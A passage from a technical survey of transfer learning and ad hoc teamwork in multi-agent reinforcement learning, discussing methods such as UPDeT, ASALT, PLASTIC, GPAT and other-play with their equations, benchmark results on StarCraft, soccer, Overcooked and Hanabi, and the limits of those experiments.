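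Da Silva and Costa sort methods by where the knowledge comes from. In intra-agent transfer, an agent reuses its own experience in a new task. In inter-agent transfer, it receives knowledge from another agent, human or machine, for example as demonstrations or advice on the next action. Copying all the data from one robot into a second robot with a similar body counts as intra-agent transfer. If the second robot already has its own experience and tries to merge the copied data with it, the transfer counts as inter-agent.

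*Causal Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of inter-agent transfer. The agents first learned routes through an empty grid. The researchers then added obstacles and recorded how a teacher agent got around each one after hitting it. From these records they built a table that lists, for each kind of collision, the sequence of moves with the shortest expected path to the goal. Learner agents looked up the table whenever they hit something, without retraining or having to coordinate with the teacher. Learners whose goals differed from the teacher's closed about half the gap between random exploration and a fully retrained policy.

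### Measuring the gain

Let $p(n)$ be the average performance after $n$ steps of training on the target task with transfer, and $p_0(n)$ the same quantity for an agent that learns from scratch. The usual measures are then

$$\text{jumpstart} = p(0) - p_0(0), \qquad \text{time to threshold } c = \min\{n : p(n) \geq c\},$$

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\sum_n p(n)}{\sum_n p_0(n)},$$

together with asymptotic performance, the level at which $p(n)$ settles. Many recent experiments allow no training on the target task at all and report only $p(0)$, which their authors call zero-shot transfer to the new task.

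Reusing old knowledge can also worsen results on these measures. According to *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this negative transfer can happen when the knowledge is out of date or the two tasks are incompatible. The measures exclude time spent on the source task unless the experimenter adds it, so a method can look very fast on the target task but take longer overall. The time spent on the source task matters less if the designer already has the source agents or will reuse them many times.

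### From three marines to five

Much of this research uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. On the map 3m, three marines fight three enemy marines, and on 5m, five fight five. A designer might train a team on 3m and then want to use it on 5m.

A marine on 3m observes up to six units: itself, two allies and three enemies. If $d$ numbers describe each unit, the network receives $6d$ numbers. The marine chooses among nine actions: moving in four directions, stopping, doing nothing, or attacking one of three enemies. 5m has ten units and eleven actions. If an ordinary network built for 3m has $h$ neurons in its first layer, that layer's weights form an $h \times 6d$ matrix, which cannot multiply a list of $10d$ numbers. Its last layer also has no outputs for attacking the fourth and fifth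 enemies.

Resizing the matrices would not solve the problem. If the list runs in the order self, allies, enemies, the fourth place holds an enemy on 3m and an ally on 5m, so weights trained on 3m would treat an ally as an enemy. The designer could build a large network from the start and fill the unused places with zeros, but this only works up to the maximum size chosen in advance.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *UPDeT*, avoided fixed sizes by treating every unit as a separate item. The same small matrix turns each unit's description into a vector. Three more shared matrices turn the vector of unit $j$ into a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. An operation called attention then computes a new vector for each unit as a weighted average over all $n$ units:

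$$z_j = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \alpha_{jm} v_m, \qquad \alpha_{jm} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_j \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The weights $\alpha_{jm}$ add up to 1 however many units there are. Going from six units to ten makes the sums longer but leaves every matrix the same size. One extra item carries the agent's memory of earlier steps.

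The output works the same way. The marine's own vector gives the values of the six actions that need no target, and each enemy's vector gives the value of attacking that enemy. That makes $6+3=9$ values on 3m and $6+5=11$ on 5m, with no new parameters. The network discards the allies' vectors because no action targets an ally, but attention has already carried information about the allies into the other vectors. When Hu and colleagues scrambled the pairing of enemies with attacks, the network did worse than an ordinary recurrent network, the standard design with a memory.

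The researchers trained UPDeT on the 3m map and continued training it on 5m and 7m. They also transferred it from 7m to 3m. They report that it converged in at least ten times fewer steps than a recurrent network also trained first on the source map, and a hundred times fewer than training from scratch. But the recurrent network kept only its memory cell and had to relearn its input and output layers for each map, so the comparison shows the disadvantage of a fixed-size input more clearly than it shows how well battle tactics transfer. The marines on the new map all belonged to one team that continued training together.

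### Skills from recordings of many tasks

A network that accepts any number of units must also learn useful ways to control them. ODIS, a 2023 method, searches recordings of several tasks for reusable skills. It first uses a view of the whole battlefield to find patterns of cooperation that recur across tasks, then trains a policy to choose the most valuable ones. *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) built on this with HiSSD, which separates common skills from task-specific ones.

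In HiSSD, a common skill is a vector that each agent computes from its own observation. Training adjusts these vectors so that together they predict the next state of the battle, with more weight on moments that went better than expected. Each agent also computes a second vector that identifies the task. Training makes these task vectors similar for observations from the same task and dissimilar for observations from different tasks. The agent chooses its action from both vectors and its current observation.

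Liu and colleagues trained on recordings of three battles (3 against 3, 5 against 6 and 9 against 10) and tested on nine others without further training. The table gives percentage win rates for some of the new battles after training on recordings of expert play.

| New battle | Plain imitation | UPDeT (offline version) | ODIS | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 92.1 | 33.0 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
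| 12 against 12 | 70.8 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 75.5 |
| 7 against 8 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 35.3 |
| 10 against 11 | 45.3 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 86.3 |
| 13 against 15 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Over all nine new battles, ODIS won an average of about 47% of the time, hardly more than plain imitation of the recorded actions. Its lead over imitation was larger on recordings of mediocre play, about 35% to 26%, perhaps because there is more to gain from picking out the good parts. HiSSD averaged about 61% on expert recordings, but without the common skills it fell to 46%, no better than imitation. No method could win with 13 units against 15. The training battles never had more than one extra enemy, so this battle differed in both the size of the disadvantage and the number of units.

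Another test varied joint failures instead of the number of units. Six agents each controlled one joint of a simulated running robot, and each new task disabled a different joint. HiSSD scored higher than ODIS on both failures not seen in training.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to improve transfer, training on recordings of more tasks and training on longer recordings of the same tasks. Training on several tasks instead of one multiplied performance on unseen tasks by 5.4 in a simulated robot warehouse, and by between 1.3 and 3.2 in three other environments. Longer recordings of the same warehouses improved performance there, but performance in new warehouses levelled off. As the researchers added warehouses to the training set, the agents got worse at those already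 in it and better at unseen ones. Larger networks improved performance on both.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound that fits this pattern. Let $J_z(\pi)$ be the return of a team policy $\pi$ on task $z$, and let $d(z, z')$ measure how much two tasks differ in their rewards and in what follows each action. Suppose that changing the task changes any policy's return by at most $L\,d(z,z')$, and that the trained policy falls short of the best possible return by at most $\varepsilon$ on every training task. Its shortfall on a new task is then at most

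$$\varepsilon + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{new}}),$$

where the minimum picks out the nearest training task. To see why, take the best policy for the new task and move it to that nearest training task, which costs it at most $Ld$. The trained policy is within $\varepsilon$ of anything achievable there, and moving it to the new task costs at most another $Ld$. Longer recordings of old tasks can only reduce $\varepsilon$, whereas additional tasks can reduce the distance. The assumption about $L$ can fail when a small change to a task has abrupt effects, as Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge.

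Their model is a single joint policy that chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking into account those it has already chosen. Because one model controls the whole team, no agent has to work with an unfamiliar partner. HiSSD's agents act on their own observations, but they too were trained together in a single run.

### Reusing frozen networks

Another approach leaves the old networks unchanged and trains new parts around them. *ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) trains small adapters that convert observations from the new task into the format the old networks accept. The signals inside the old networks feed into the corresponding layers of a new network, which learns how much weight to give them. The new network also receives the original observation, so it can learn things the old agents did not learn. A second set of adapters does the same for the critics, the networks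 that estimate value during training.

When the team moved from 3m to 8m, ASALT needed about 54,000 steps to reach 80% of the final reward, while training from scratch needed 510,000. The final win rates were almost equal, at 82% with ASALT and 80% from scratch. In the other direction, from 8m to 3m, ASALT was again about ten times faster but finished slightly lower, at 94% against 96%. Transfer saved learning time without producing a better team. The saving was smaller in hours than in steps, since full training on 8m took 27 hours with ASALT and 49 hours from scratch.

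Akula and colleagues also tested for negative transfer by choosing pairs of maps that call for conflicting tactics. In one test, agents trained on a battle of ten marines against eleven were moved to a map called *corridor*. Training from scratch on *corridor* took 8.9 million steps and reached a final win rate of 89%. An earlier transfer method, LA-QTransformer, took 11.8 million steps and reached only 71%, while ASALT took 2.9 million and reached 89%. Reusing the critics, which estimate value, did not always improve the final result. In transfer from 3m to 8m, a version that reused only the old policies finished slightly better than one that also reused the critics, though it learned more slowly at first.

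ASALT trains all the agents together on the new map with a shared critic, so teammates at test time have already trained with each other there, even when the source agents come from a different battle.

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *MATES*, begin with a policy that has never had a teammate. They train a single agent to do the task alone, for example to find its way across a map, and then freeze it. In a team, each agent's observation consists of $o_i$, what it would have observed alone, and $N_i$, information about its neighbours. An adapter $C_\phi$ combines them into an altered observation that the solo policy can process:

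$$\pi(a_i \mid o_i, N_i) = \pi_{\text{solo}}\big(a_i \mid C_\phi(o_i, N_i)\big).$$

For example, the adapter might make an approaching robot look like a wall, so that a policy that has only learned to avoid walls also avoids robots. Training updates the adapter's parameters $\phi$ and, optionally, the critic's last layer, while the rest of the solo policy stays fixed.

Across three tasks (finding paths on a grid, navigating to goals and searching for targets), MATES trained 3.5% to 7.3% as many parameters as full training would. In the navigation task, it trained 5,029 parameters instead of 142,602. Abboud and Gal state in their abstract that MATES consistently outperformed training from scratch, but they describe the detailed results more cautiously, as competitive with the alternatives. The evidence that the solo policy matters is stronger. When they replaced it with a frozen network of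 random weights, the adapter recovered only limited performance. The solo policy could do the tasks without an adapter, but it generally fell further behind MATES as the team grew.

After training with 64 agents on the grid and 8 in the other two tasks, MATES also worked at team sizes it had not trained on. $N_i$ has a fixed size, so the network does not need to grow with the team. But all the agents share one adapter and one solo policy, so each added teammate is a copy of the same agent. If the copies had all learned to pass each other on the left, for example, that habit would work as well with a hundred robots as with eight, but would fail with a robot that passes on the right.

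### Choosing which policy to transfer

If each agent in the source team has trained its own network, a larger team raises the question of which network the additional agents should use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *ADAPT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, let every agent consult all of them at every step. Each source network $k$ proposes the action it values most, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest score on an index called FINE:

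$$F_t^k = \frac{\max_u Q_t^k(u)}{\max_u Q_0^k(u)}.$$

Here $Q_t^k(u)$ is network $k$'s estimate, at time $t$, of the return from action $u$. Dividing by the network's estimate at the start of the episode is meant to correct for networks that overestimate all returns. For example, a network whose estimate has fallen from 30 to 12 has an index of 0.4, and one whose estimate has fallen from 10 to 6 has an index of 0.6. The agent follows the second network, although its current estimate is lower.

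Zhang and colleagues justify the index by rewriting it in terms of the rewards collected so far:

$$F_t^k = \frac{1}{\gamma^t}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{m=0}^{t-1}\gamma^m r_m}{\max_u Q_0^k(u)}\right).$$

A high index would mean that most of the return is still to come, which they interpret as foresight. This argument has a weakness, because all the networks evaluate the same episode and so share the same rewards $r_m$. If the equation held exactly and the rewards so far were positive, the index would always favour the network with the highest initial estimate, which may just be the one that most overestimates the return. The case for FINE therefore depends on the experiments.

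The networks in ADAPT treat each object as a separate item, much as UPDeT does, but the agents do not share observations or a critic during training. After training on 3m, where it won 99% of battles, ADAPT with FINE won 47% on 5m with no further training. A majority vote among the same networks won 43%, and UPDeT won 39%. From 5m to 7m, the figures were 86%, 73% and 63%, in the same order. FINE also did better than voting on nine of twelve new versions of a chase game in which predators hunt prey that move mostly at random. In one group of these tests, the score on the source task was a poor guide to transfer. UPDeT won 93% on the source task and ADAPT won 83%, but when ten predators hunted twelve prey, UPDeT won only 29% and ADAPT with FINE won 63%.

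ADAPT mixes its source policies more freely than the other methods, since a marine may switch between networks from one moment to the next. But all those networks come from a team that trained together, so its marines, like those in the other methods, work with familiar partners.

### A new partner as a new task

On paper, a change of partner is just another change of task. If the partner's policy $\pi_{-e}$ is fixed and depends only on the current state, the ego agent can treat it as part of the environment:

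$$P_{\pi_{-e}}(s' \mid s, a_e) = \sum_{a_{-e}} \pi_{-e}(a_{-e} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_e, a_{-e}).$$

A new partner, like a new map, changes what follows each of the ego agent's actions, so the bound of Hidaoui and colleagues would apply to partners as well. But practising on more tasks may not reduce the bound's distance term. Two robots that have learned to swerve left can practise on a hundred roads and remain just as far, by this measure, from a partner that swerves right. Even on the same road with the same reward, that partner produces a different next state every time, so the distance is as large as the measure allows and the bound no longer rules out complete failure.

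The marine battles could have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues noticed that a UPDeT marine had learned to attack the enemy with the lowest health. When all the marines do this, they concentrate their fire, and the tactic works for five marines as well as for three. A marine trained on another team might be just as competent but disrupt this tactic by always attacking the nearest enemy. An experimenter could test this by training several teams separately on 3m, then combining marines from different teams on 5m. None of the experiments above did this, so a high win rate on a new map is very weak evidence that a policy will work with new partners.

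These methods could still help an ad hoc agent, which would not have to relearn how to move or shoot while it works out what its teammates are doing. However, Da Silva and Costa observed in 2019 that methods for adapting to other agents very rarely handled a change of task as well, because it was already hard to detect when and how a teammate's strategy had changed. A sudden fall in reward might come from a change in either the task or a teammate's strategy. Later work on this problem includes methods such as GPAT, which reuse policies across teams, and agents that train in many different kitchens before they meet a new partner.

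## Ad hoc teamwork experiments with libraries of known partners

An agent that has worked with several teammates can store what it learned about each one and reuse it with a new teammate who behaves similarly. Researchers call each stored pattern of behaviour a type, and the collection is the agent's library. Mirsky and colleagues describe type-based methods as assuming that every new teammate behaves like one of the stored types. The agent then only has to recognise which type its teammate is, which is much easier than learning the teammate's behaviour from scratch.

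### PLASTIC step by step

The best-known method of this kind is PLASTIC, short for "Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation". *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions with the same outline. Before meeting the new team, the agent learns about each past team. It starts play with a belief that gives each teammate type a probability, usually the same for all. Whenever its teammates move, it raises the probability of the types that predicted the move well and uses the new belief to choose its next action.

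PLASTIC-Model stores a model of how each type of teammate behaves. In the experiments, this was a decision tree that takes the players' positions and gives a probability for each move the teammate could make next. To choose an action, the agent simulates many possible continuations of the game, drawing one type from its belief for each simulation, and takes the action that worked out best.

PLASTIC-Policy is for games that are too complicated to simulate accurately. For each past team, it stores a trained policy for playing with that team and records of past play. To check whether the new team resembles an old one, it finds the most similar recorded situation and compares what happened next with what has just happened. It then follows the policy for the most probable team.

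Let $b(m)$ be the current probability of type $m$, and $P(a \mid m)$ the probability that this type gave to the move $a$ the agent has just seen. Bayes' theorem would multiply the two and rescale the results to add up to 1. But a single move that a type considers impossible would then eliminate it for good, even if all its other predictions were right. No stored type describes a stranger exactly, so Barrett and colleagues use a more forgiving rule:

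$$b_{\text{new}}(m) \propto \big(1 - \eta\,[1 - P(a \mid m)]\big)\, b(m), \qquad \eta \leq \tfrac12.$$

Suppose the library has a greedy hunter, which heads for the nearest free spot beside the prey, and a considerate hunter, which sometimes steps aside for others. The new teammate heads straight for the prey twice and then steps aside, which the greedy type never does. With $\eta = 0.5$ and equal starting probabilities, the belief about the teammate's type changes as follows.

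| Observed move | $P(a \mid \text{greedy})$ | $P(a \mid \text{considerate})$ | Multipliers | Belief in greedy, PLASTIC | Belief in greedy, Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Straight ahead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Steps aside | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.51 | 0 |

After the third move, PLASTIC still rates the greedy type as slightly more likely, whereas Bayes' theorem gives it a probability of zero. However, PLASTIC's smaller updates also make it learn more slowly. In the soccer experiments $\eta$ was 0.1, so even a type that is always wrong loses only a tenth of its weight per observation. It takes 22 observations to move the odds against that type from even to ten to one.

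The rule can favour the wrong type when teammates act partly at random, although Barrett and colleagues write that it is guaranteed to find the true type if the library contains it. Suppose a teammate goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, and the library also has a type that always goes left. The true type gives the observed moves an average probability of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while the always-left type gives them an average of 0.6. With $\eta = 0.1$, the belief drifts towards the always-left type. This mistake may be harmless if both types call for the same response.

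### Students' predators

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in a pursuit game. Four predators on a 20-by-20 grid with wrap-around edges try to surround a prey that moves at random, and the score is the number of captures in 500 steps. Computer science students at Bar-Ilan University had written teams of predators for coursework that did not mention ad hoc teamwork. Barrett and colleagues took 29 of the 31 teams from one class and replaced one predator in each with the ego agent, which had the remaining three as teammates.

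In one test, the library had only four hand-written types, none of which was a student's program. Teams with the ego agent captured the prey 13.36 times on average, compared with 9.97 for the students' original teams. Barrett and colleagues found this surprising because one might expect an agent with the wrong models to do worse than the predator it replaced.

However, the hand-written types barely predicted the behaviour of the students' predators, scoring 0.098 on the article's scale, where 0 is a uniform guess and 1 is perfect prediction. The ego agent also knew the exact rules of the game and could plan ahead, whereas some of the predators it replaced played poorly. Its lead over them may therefore come as much from planning as from recognising its partners.

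Comparing libraries better isolates the value of recognition. The agent watched each student team for 50,000 steps and learned one decision tree per team. It scored highest with the teammates' actual program, then with the correct tree alone, then with all 29 trees, and then with the 28 trees left after excluding the current team's. Copying the missing predator scored lowest. Every difference was statistically significant, so leaving the current team's tree out of the library lowered the score, though not to the level of copying. The article shows the size of this drop only in a chart.

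Those 28 trees still came from students in the same course, who might have had similar ideas. In an earlier paper on the same game, *Learning Teammate Models for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Barrett, Stone and colleagues (2012) tested trees from one class on 12 teams from another. The agent took slightly longer to catch the prey with its 29 learned types than with the hand-written ones, but it was much faster than an agent that copied its teammates. A few types an expert chose for variety can evidently be as useful as many learned from similar people.

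If the agent can watch its new team briefly before joining, it can also transfer knowledge from old teams. An algorithm called TwoStageTransfer weights each old team's records by how much they help to predict the new team's moves, then trains a new tree on the weighted mixture. In the 2017 experiments, the agent did better with the library and such a tree, based on 100 steps of watching the new team, than with the library alone. The 2012 paper reported that when the agent relied on only 10 or 100 steps of observation, the predators failed to catch the prey within 10,000 steps in about 1% of episodes.

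### Soccer teams from an international competition

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Policy in half field offense, a simulated soccer drill in which attackers try to score before the defenders get the ball or time runs out. The teammates were programs from seven teams, including six of the top eight in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, an annual robot soccer competition. The ego agent practised with each team for 100,000 short games, then joined one of the seven without knowing which.

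With two attackers and two defenders, PLASTIC ranked the correct team as the most probable 90% of the time after five games, but it took more than 15 games to give that team a probability above 90%. PLASTIC soon scored about as often as an agent that knew its teammate from the start. A single policy trained on data from all seven teams scored in 38.2% of games. An agent that chose between the seven policies only by how often they led to goals needed about 1,750 games to do equally well. PLASTIC learns faster because it observes how its teammates move and does not have to wait for goals, which depend heavily on luck.

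These soccer tests do not show how well PLASTIC-Policy works with unknown teammates, because the library always contained the current team. Neves and Sardinha (2022) left the current teammate out of the library in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*. They used five teammates in the two-against-two game and gave the agent policies only for the four it was not playing with. They compared PLASTIC with their own method, OTLPP, which observes 25 games, copies the network for the most similar old teammate and continues training the copy with the new teammate.

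| New teammate | PLASTIC, percentage of games with a goal | OTLPP |
|---|---|---|
| helios | 61 | 62 |
| aut | 55 | 58 |
| gliders | 53 | 51 |
| receptivity | 47 | 52 |

Neves and Sardinha say PLASTIC is effective only when the new team resembles one in the library. By that standard, these teammates must have been fairly similar, because an agent that could retrain over 100,000 games gained at most five percentage points and once did worse. Developers in different countries wrote the programs independently, but according to Barrett and colleagues, many teams in this league build on the same published code, agent2d. The results support using a library within this league but provide little evidence about teammates with an unrelated style of play.

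### Replacing the list of types with a learned representation

Other type-based methods changed how the agent identifies its teammate. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) mentions one that uses an attention network to account for the order of events, and another that detects when a teammate changes its behaviour. Both keep a fixed list of types. Such a list has no entry for a teammate halfway between two types, so other researchers have replaced it with a vector that a neural network computes from the history of play.

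*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) uses LIAM as a point of comparison. In LIAM, a recurrent network encodes the ego agent's observations and actions so far as a vector $z_t$. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the teammates' observations and actions from $z_t$ alone, which forces $z_t to contain information about the teammates. The ego agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, z_t)$, takes both its current observation and $z_t$ as input. At test time the agent doesn't need the teammates' observations, because only the second network used them.

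MeLIBA, another method from the same period, uses a network that outputs a probability distribution over vectors, which is closer to PLASTIC's belief. The network learns by predicting the other agent's next action. One part of the representation describes the partner's lasting character and another its changing internal state. The policy receives the uncertainty as well as the best guess, so it can learn to take an action mainly because the response will reveal what kind of partner it has. Later re-examinations of the benchmarks tested whether LIAM and MeLIBA do better than plain reinforcement learning.

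Neither method needs a designer to list types, but both still depend on which partners they are trained with. If those partners differ only in which object they collect first, nothing in training leads the network to represent anything else about them. The network will still produce a vector for a teammate that differs in some other way, and the policy will act on that vector.

### Teams whose membership changes

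In an open team, agents may join or leave during a task. Mirsky and colleagues name Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) as a method for this case. GPL treats the agents as points in a graph. It computes a type vector for each teammate, predicts that teammate's next action, and estimates the value of a joint action by adding up terms for single agents and for pairs:

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_j Q_j(a_j \mid s) + \sum_{j<k} Q_{jk}(a_j, a_k \mid s).$$

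The ego agent averages this value over its teammates' predicted actions and takes the action with the highest average. Shared networks compute all the terms, so a new teammate adds terms to the sums but no parameters, much as an extra marine does in UPDeT. The pair terms can represent, for example, that lifting a heavy object is valuable only if a particular teammate lifts it too.

In all these methods the designer controls a single agent. N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a problem setting from 2024, also covers cases where the designer controls several, as when a company sends three of its robots to join four from elsewhere. It reduces to ordinary ad hoc teamwork when the designer controls one agent, and to ordinary cooperative training when the designer controls them all. In the robot example, the company's three robots can rely on conventions among themselves but not with the other four. Training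 them one at a time as separate ego agents would waste the coordination available within the group.

### GPAT: combining policies from several teams

PLASTIC-Policy follows one stored policy at a time, which is a problem when working with the new partner requires parts of several. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) presents GPAT, which uses the whole library at every step. It does not estimate the partner's type or learn with the new team. It transfers knowledge between teams much as the methods in the previous section transfer it between tasks.

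GPAT starts from generalised policy improvement, a technique from single-agent transfer learning. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows stored policy $i$. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q_i(s, a).$$

If the values are correct for the new task, this rule does at least as well as every policy in the library. In single-agent transfer, the values are easy to correct when only the reward changes. But a new teammate changes the consequences of each action, and the stored values are still based on the old teammates, so the guarantee no longer holds.

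Nigam and colleagues try to reduce this error with difference rewards, which estimate how much the ego agent itself contributed. The difference reward is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have had if the ego agent had acted at random:

$$\Delta r = r(s, a_e, a_{-e}) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} r(s, b, a_{-e}).$$

Suppose the ego agent has four possible moves, and one of them collects an object worth 1. If it makes that move, its difference reward is $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. If the teammate collects the object instead, the team still earns 1, but the ego agent's difference reward is $1 - 1 = 0$ because its move did not affect the team's reward.

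This calculation needs little computing time when the reward is a weighted sum of countable events, such as red, orange and yellow objects collected. While learning each policy, the agent learns how many of each object the team can expect to collect from any state, with later objects counting for less. GPAT then fits new weights so that the weighted counts predict the difference reward. This fitting took only ten episodes per old team. If the old teammate usually collected the yellow objects, yellow gets a low weight.

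In the foraging game, for example, one stored policy collects red objects and another collects orange ones, while the new partner collects only yellow. Once all the red objects are gone, the agent should switch to orange. Under the ordinary team reward, the red policy still had a value of 0.719 and the orange one 0.320, because the red policy's old partner would have collected everything that remained. With difference rewards, the values were 0.298 for red and 0.564 for orange, and the agent switched.

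### Where GPAT worked and where it failed

Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with three other ways of using the same old teams. The first was a single policy trained with all of them. The second, labelled PLASTIC, skipped the inference and used whichever stored policy worked best with the new partner, so it represents perfect recognition. The third blended the stored policies equally. The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the return of an agent trained with the new partner.

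| Test | GPAT | Single policy | PLASTIC | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, half of the stored skills useful | 95.9 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 57.5 |
| Foraging, all stored skills useful | 94.5 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Foraging, no stored skill useful | 69.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Predator-prey | 86.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 61.6 |
| Overcooked | 35.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

In the predator-prey game, one stored policy hunts the two prey on the right and the other hunts the two on the left. The new partners leave one prey on each side, so the agent needs half of each policy. In Overcooked, soup needs both an onion and a tomato. The ego agent had learned to add tomatoes for a partner who preferred onions, and onions for one who preferred tomatoes. The new partner preferred to handle dishes, so the ego agent had to add both ingredients. GPAT did far better than the other methods but earned little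 more than a third of the possible reward. The single policy rarely added either ingredient, although it had learned to add both during training.

The foraging tests with all skills useful and with none useful had the same library of two policies, one that collected red objects and one that collected orange. GPAT came first in the test with all skills useful, where the new partner collected yellow objects. It came last in the test with no useful skill, where the partner collected red and orange and left the yellow objects to the ego agent. Removing difference rewards raised GPAT's result from 69.7% to 76.7% when no skill was useful, but lowered it from 94.5% to 82.0% when all were.

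Changing one teammate was therefore enough to reverse the ranking of the methods. The researchers had designed each partner to leave particular jobs undone, and in four of the five tests the library could supply the skills for those jobs. The foraging, Overcooked and predator-prey tests also used only two old teams each, which suits a method that combines existing skills but gives a single policy little variety to learn from. The results are good evidence that an agent can combine skills from different partnerships, but much weaker evidence about how often a real stranger will need a combination the agent already has.

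Nigam and colleagues also ran the foraging game on two small wheeled robots in a 12-foot square area, with cameras tracking their positions. As intended, the ego robot collected the red and orange objects while its partner collected the yellow ones. This shows that GPAT's decisions can control physical robots when the system is given the exact position of everything. The demonstration did not test whether the robots could recognise a partner's behaviour from their own imperfect sensors.

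### Partners with different goals

All these experiments assume that cooperating is worthwhile. Taylor-Davies and colleagues instead study partners whose goals may differ from the ego agent's. In one of their games, two agents on a grid earn a reward of 1 for reaching the same corner, but only if it is a corner they value. Either agent can instead go to the centre alone for a reward of 0.2. If the two agents value no corner in common, the ego agent should go to the centre.

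Let $G_e$ be the goals that reward the ego agent, $G_p$ those that reward the partner, and $G_{\text{solo}}$ those that one agent can achieve alone. The goals worth pursuing are then

$$G^* = G_e \cap (G_p \cup G_{\text{solo}}).$$

An agent can go wrong by pursuing something it doesn't value, waiting for help that will never come, or working alone when a willing partner is available. The ego agent sees only a noisy cue to its partner's goals.

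The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from achieving it. It first learns from recordings of other agents to imitate the movements that lead to each goal, without labels for the goals. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue with the current partner. GRILL earned higher returns than LIAM, another partner-modelling method and plain reinforcement learning, both in the corner game and in one where agents gather fruit. It was also better at distinguishing partners worth joining from those with nothing in common. Adding a LIAM-style component that predicts the partner's actions helped less when the cue revealed more about the partner's goals, as one would expect if the component and the cue supply the same information.

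GRILL can reuse movements because it assumes that all agents would pursue a given goal in the same way. This is plausible for the hand-written agents that produced the recordings in these experiments. It would be less plausible for a partner who wants to reach the same corner but does so in an unfamiliar way, or who expects the ego agent to go first.

### The RoboCup drop-in competitions

RoboCup's drop-in player competitions come closer to a field test, because no single researcher chooses the teammates. Entrants supply players for mixed teams, which the organisers change from game to game. Each player therefore has to cooperate with other groups' programs while those programs try to adapt to it. In Barrett and colleagues' soccer experiments, by contrast, the teammates were programs written to play with copies of themselves.

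The simulation leagues ranked players by their teams' average goal difference. In the league where everyone uses the same model of humanoid robot, human judges also scored how well each robot played with its teammates. Goals are scarce and all the players on a team share the result, so a few games are not enough to tell a good player from one with good teammates. Judges can credit a useful pass even if no goal follows, but they have to decide what counts as good teamwork.

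The entrants are also a selected group, all programmed to follow the rules of robot soccer and play well with unfamiliar teammates, which makes them easier partners than a program that ignores newcomers. A robot that is fast and shoots accurately can also rank highly without adapting to anyone. To find out how much adaptation contributes, the organisers would have to enter the same robot twice, once with its partner modelling switched off.

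## Cross-play experiments on removing arbitrary conventions

A typical cross-play experiment pairs agents trained with the same algorithm that differ only in random seed and sometimes in network design. If the agents play well with their training partners but badly with each other, they have probably learned conventions that depend on chance. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, mostly in Hanabi.

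### Other-play in Hanabi: shuffling the colours

Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways to rename Hanabi's five colours as the symmetries for other-play. The ranks have to keep their names because each stack rises from 1 to 5. At the start of every training game, each player draws its own renaming at random, so a red card may look blue to Alice and green to Bob. If Alice hints "blue", the program translates this into red and then into green for Bob, who learns which of his cards look green to him.

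The translation preserves the facts in the hint, so Bob still knows which cards share a colour and which stack they belong on. But a private code such as "blue means discard your oldest card" fails, because Bob hears Alice's "blue" as each of the five colour names equally often.

Hu and colleagues added this shuffling to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts whether each card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each combination they trained 12 models, three with each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

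| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores hardly changed, so the differences in cross-play could not have been predicted from them. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone. Hu and colleagues think the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on facts and confident predictions, which are the same in every run.

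The last column shows that a single outlier lowers some of the averages considerably. Removing one of the 12 other-play models raises the average from 15.32 to 18.28, which implies that this model scored only about 0.5 with the other eleven. The same calculation shows a similar outlier among the models with only the auxiliary task. With both additions, even the worst model averaged about 20.

### Codes that survive the shuffling

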